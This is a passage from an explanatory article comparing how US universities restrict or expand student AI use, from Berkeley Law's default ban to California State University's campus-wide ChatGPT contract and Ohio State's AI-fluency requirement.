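Hoofnagle called policing AI a "Sisyphean task" and said he was not sure the policy would work. Ordinary searches on Lexis and Westlaw, the main legal research databases, now return AI summaries, and the school "obviously can't ban search".

### The objection that lawyers use AI every day

LawFuel's *Berkeley Law’s AI Crackdown vs. Reality* cites an industry survey in which 69 percent of legal professionals used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for work in 2026, up from about 31 percent a year earlier. They used them for research, drafting, revising, summarising and brainstorming, which are similar to the steps Berkeley forbids.

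Bob Ambrogi, the lawyer and journalist behind LawNext, argues that law school is the safest place to learn to supervise these tools, because mistakes there affect a student's grade rather than a client's case. Courts have found that AI produced non-existent or misrepresented citations in nearly 1,400 cases, 957 of them American. Both Ambrogi and Hoofnagle can cite this figure, Ambrogi as a reason to teach checking and Hoofnagle as a sign of what happens when people rely on work they can't judge.

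The school accepts in its policy that future lawyers may have to use AI fluently, but maintains that "thinking remains the sine qua non of good lawyering". Hoofnagle says that a student who hasn't learned to analyse a case and argue from it can't recognise a good argument when a chatbot produces one. He compares the ban to not giving a second-grader a calculator. Palo Alto's superintendent used calculators to argue the opposite in 2023. Hoofnagle wrote that the aim in class is the best paper "that the student is capable of", not the best possible paper.

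This is a good answer for first-year students, and Ambrogi largely accepts it for them, but he objects to the ban covering all three years. Jonathan Glater, another Berkeley law professor, thinks the strict rule makes sense in an introductory class but would be "weird" in an advanced one that prepares students to use AI in practice. Glater can opt out, so the disagreement is mostly about how many of his colleagues will. Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the default is what students will fear and employers will read. Experience elsewhere partly supports him, because instructors who are free to set an AI rule often set none.

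One of Ambrogi's own proposals, having students correct a deliberately flawed brief written by AI, fits the policy as it stands. If the instructor hands out the brief, the students don't need to use a chatbot.

The bans on translation and grammar correction are harder to defend. Daniel Linna, of Northwestern University's law school, called them "extreme" and said they could affect international students, non-native speakers and first-generation students most. A student who works out an argument in Korean and has software translate it has done the reasoning herself, so Hoofnagle's main argument doesn't apply to her. The school could reply that translation, like grammar correction, may change what she wrote without her noticing, or that writing in English is itself part of the training. Linna also expects unfair enforcement, because detectors are unreliable and teachers will rely on their own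 suspicions.

Chandler added that the policy regulates students but not faculty. Students elsewhere have made the same complaint. Palmer (2026) reported in *New in AI* that a petition against professors' use of AI at Eastern Illinois University had 529 signatures by November.

### What other law schools chose

Howard Wasserman of Florida International University thinks Berkeley's policy "should be the model for us all". From 1 August, Columbia's law school adopted a new default that lets students use AI to "support learning" but restricts its role in written work and original argument, according to Law360's *New AI Policy At Columbia Law Permits Use Within Guardrails*. George Washington University Law School's *AI and Legal Technology in Academic Exercises Use Policy* sets an interim default for coursework and exempts casework in the school's clinics, where separate confidentiality rules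 apply.

The University of Chicago's law school still allows grammar correction. William Hubbard, its deputy dean, shares Berkeley's worry that students will lean on AI too much, but prefers "designing the classroom in a way that makes the AI use impossible". *U. Chicago Law School bans phones, laptops from classrooms* (The College Fix, 2026) reports that the school announced in July that it would ban phones, tablets and laptops during class from the autumn. Without a device, a student can't secretly consult a chatbot when a professor calls on her. This rule is far easier to enforce than Berkeley's, but it doesn't affect papers written at home.

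### Writing without AI as part of the degree

In September 2026, Boston University's English faculty voted for a new learning outcome that requires English majors to show they can produce writing that is "sustained, original, and generated without the assistance of AI". The department had not yet explained how it would assess this, according to *Boston University Adds AI-Free Writing Requirement for English Majors* (Agraz, 2026). The requirement applies whatever the rules of a particular course, and instructors still decide whether students may use AI in their own courses. Under a conduct code in force since 1 July, however, any use that instructors have not expressly authorized can count as misconduct.

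The same university offers a course in writing with generative AI. In 2024 its task force recommended that the university "critically embrace" the technology and tie any restriction to a learning objective. The English requirement follows that advice more closely than most bans do, because it specifies the ability that AI would prevent a student from showing.

The University of Chicago similarly plans to require all first-year students to take an AI-free writing course from autumn 2027. The new centre running the course will also let students and staff experiment with writing technologies "both old and new".

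### Brown, Brandeis and Harvard Extension

In March 2025, Brown University's provost, Francis Doyle, set up the committee that produced the university's July 2026 report. The committee found that students and teaching staff had been using generative AI much more since 2024. Many students who responded to its consultation said they used AI to learn new concepts. Doyle does not specify in his letter introducing the report whether the baseline rule Brown is discussing would be a default that instructors could override, as at Berkeley Law, or a minimum that would bind every course and so take decisions away from instructors.

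Brandeis University, near Boston, already has a default rule that students may not use AI where an instructor has given no guidance. In August it sent students a clarified version of its rules, which also say that instructors should state an AI policy for each course. The university offers four sample statements, from restrictive to permissive, and advises staff not to rely on detection software alone.

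The student newspaper, The Justice, then tested whether students understood the default. In *As Brandeis clarifies its generative AI policies, some questions remain among students* (2026), only 42 percent of respondents knew that they may not use AI without an instructor's written permission. The rest thought they could use it at least to some degree. Seventy-one percent knew that the integrity policy had rules on AI but had not read them. Only 31 students answered, so these figures are rough, but they are a reason to doubt the larger survey in which 87 percent of students said they knew when they could use AI. The misunderstanding may do little harm at Brandeis, where 87 percent of the newspaper's respondents said all or most of their courses had an AI statement.

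Some instructors at Harvard Extension School, which teaches mostly online, are relaxing their bans. Graeme Bird, who teaches quantitative reasoning, banned all AI use for years until colleagues persuaded him to allow it for explaining confusing terms and generating practice problems. He told The Harvard Crimson that he has "no idea" how many students use it (*Harvard Extension School Instructors Navigate AI in the Classroom Amid Decentralized Policies*, 2026). He does not need to know, because his final exam is closed-book and a person supervises it.

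Two of his colleagues, Robin Haynes and Roopali Roy, forbid AI on graded biochemistry work but let students use it to make study guides. They give pop quizzes in class and say that recent exam averages are close to those of five years ago, which is mildly reassuring about their own course. The school's Writing Program, much like Berkeley Law, bans AI at every stage from brainstorming to editing, because its courses teach those stages.

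### Buying a chatbot for everyone

The largest experiment in expanding AI use is at California State University, which has 22 campuses and about 470,000 students and is separate from the University of California. In February 2025 it announced a $17 million no-bid contract with OpenAI for ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for educational institutions. It has since renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year, according to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026).

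California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* gives the price as $1.60 per user, compared with $8 per user per month for the nearest competitor. The $1.60 must also be monthly, since $13 million a year spread over the 675,000 users the system expects is about $1.60 per user per month. The university gives equal access as a central reason for buying, along with data protection and preparing students for work. An internal 2024 planning document obtained by NPR also described the partnership as a "huge branding" opportunity.

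The results so far come mainly from a survey that more than 94,000 students and employees answered in autumn 2025. More than half of the students used AI regularly for coursework. About 64 percent said AI had helped their learning and 35 percent said it had harmed their learning, but roughly 65 percent doubted that AI was benefiting education overall. Among faculty, 56 percent reported that AI had a positive effect on their work and 52 percent reported a negative effect, so some reported both. The survey did not measure learning itself, which students can easily misjudge.

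About 84 percent of students in the survey said they used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those, or roughly one student in five overall, used the version that CSU pays for. If staff used it at the same rate and nothing has changed since, each active account costs the university between seven and eight dollars a month. This weakens the argument that CSU should pay for ChatGPT to give students equal access, but the argument still applies to Sejal Daterao, a master's student in Long Beach who told NPR that she would struggle to pay for a premium subscription.

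Opponents of the contract had collected more than 3,300 signatures by April (Los Angeles Times, *A $17-million bet brought ChatGPT to CSU campuses*, 2026). In October, students at San Diego State University called on the California State University system to cancel the contract (Hyson, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*, 2026). The more practical problem is teaching. In the survey, 67 percent of students felt that their professors did not teach them to use AI effectively, and more than 70 percent of faculty wanted formal training (Piedmont Exedra, *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*).

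The University of Southern California, a private university, pays $3.1 million a year for ChatGPT for 80,000 people, or just over $3 a month each. The University of California's agreement costs $1.2 million for the year from 1 December 2026. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the agreement covers all students and faculty.

In that case, the main objection was to how the university made the decision. Susannah Scott, who chairs the Academic Senate's council, wrote that the senate learned of the final decision one hour before the announcement, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). She said the council did not oppose AI or giving researchers access to it.

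### Requiring AI skills of every student

In June 2025, Ohio State University announced that every undergraduate from the class of 2029 onwards would graduate "AI fluent", meaning able to apply AI in their own field. The university has more than 45,000 undergraduates, according to Axios' *How Ohio State is making AI part of every major* (2025). A seminar that all first-year students take now introduces AI, and workshops and an optional generative AI course teach more. Insight Into Academia's *Ohio State Makes AI Fluency a Graduation Requirement for Undergraduates* describes the course as mandatory, but Ohio State's *AI Fluency* lists it as available to all majors.

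By February 2026 Ohio State's colleges had drawn up plans for teaching AI within each major, and the university reported strong early interest in a teaching qualification for staff (Ohio State, 2026). These are signs of activity, but there can be no evidence about graduates before 2029. *Study shows AI's negative effects as Ohio State University requires students* (Shillcock, 2025) reported that the university had not studied how AI affects learning before it launched its AI plan.

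Indiana University Bloomington and Purdue University added required AI courses for the school year beginning in autumn 2026, according to Vesperini's *IU, Purdue add AI requirements to curriculum ahead of new school year* (2026). Cornell started a programme in "critical" AI literacy for all first-year undergraduates at about the same time.

The usual argument for such requirements is that AI skills improve job prospects. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI is remaking the workforce faster than universities can decide how*, cites a PwC study that found workers with AI skills earned 62 percent more on average. That is weak evidence for a compulsory course, because these workers probably also differ from others in occupation, education and experience.

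### How one university can do both

A campus licence gives students access to a chatbot under terms the university has negotiated, but it doesn't determine how they may use it in work they hand in. Both Californian systems leave that decision to teaching staff. A Berkeley law student can therefore use the university's ChatGPT to prepare for class, but would break her school's rule by asking it to tidy a paragraph of her memo. The licence probably adds little temptation to break such rules, since most of CSU's ChatGPT users were already using the free version.

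A university can consistently restrict and expand AI use if it decides which abilities students have to show unaided and opens other tasks to AI. Jennifer Trainor, who teaches English at San Francisco State University, does this within one course. Her students brainstorm and draft by hand in class, and may then edit with AI if they reflect critically on the changes it made. Trainor sees the drafts being written, so she knows what her students can do without help. An introductory Python course at North Carolina State University lets students use AI on assignments but requires them to upload their prompts and the AI's answers. If students upload everything, the instructor can see how they used AI, but would need a supervised test to find out whether they could have written the program alone.

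Choosing the abilities is the hard part, because the importance of a task depends on the course. Correcting grammar is a chore in a biochemistry report but part of the subject in a writing course. This is a good reason to let departments choose, as Boston University did, rather than write one list for the whole university. But students then have to keep track of several lists. At Brandeis, 77 percent of those surveyed said the rules differed between their courses.

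Universities also disagree about when to teach AI. Berkeley Law wants students to learn to reason first and generally leaves its AI courses until late in the degree, while Ohio State introduces AI in the first year. Berkeley's approach is safer where students need a skill to judge a chatbot's output, as in legal argument. Ohio State's has the advantage of teaching students early where chatbots fail, since they will use them from their first week whatever the university does. None of the learning experiments described earlier compared the two approaches. The first Ohio State class under the fluency requirement and the first law students to spend three full years under Berkeley's default will both graduate in 2029.
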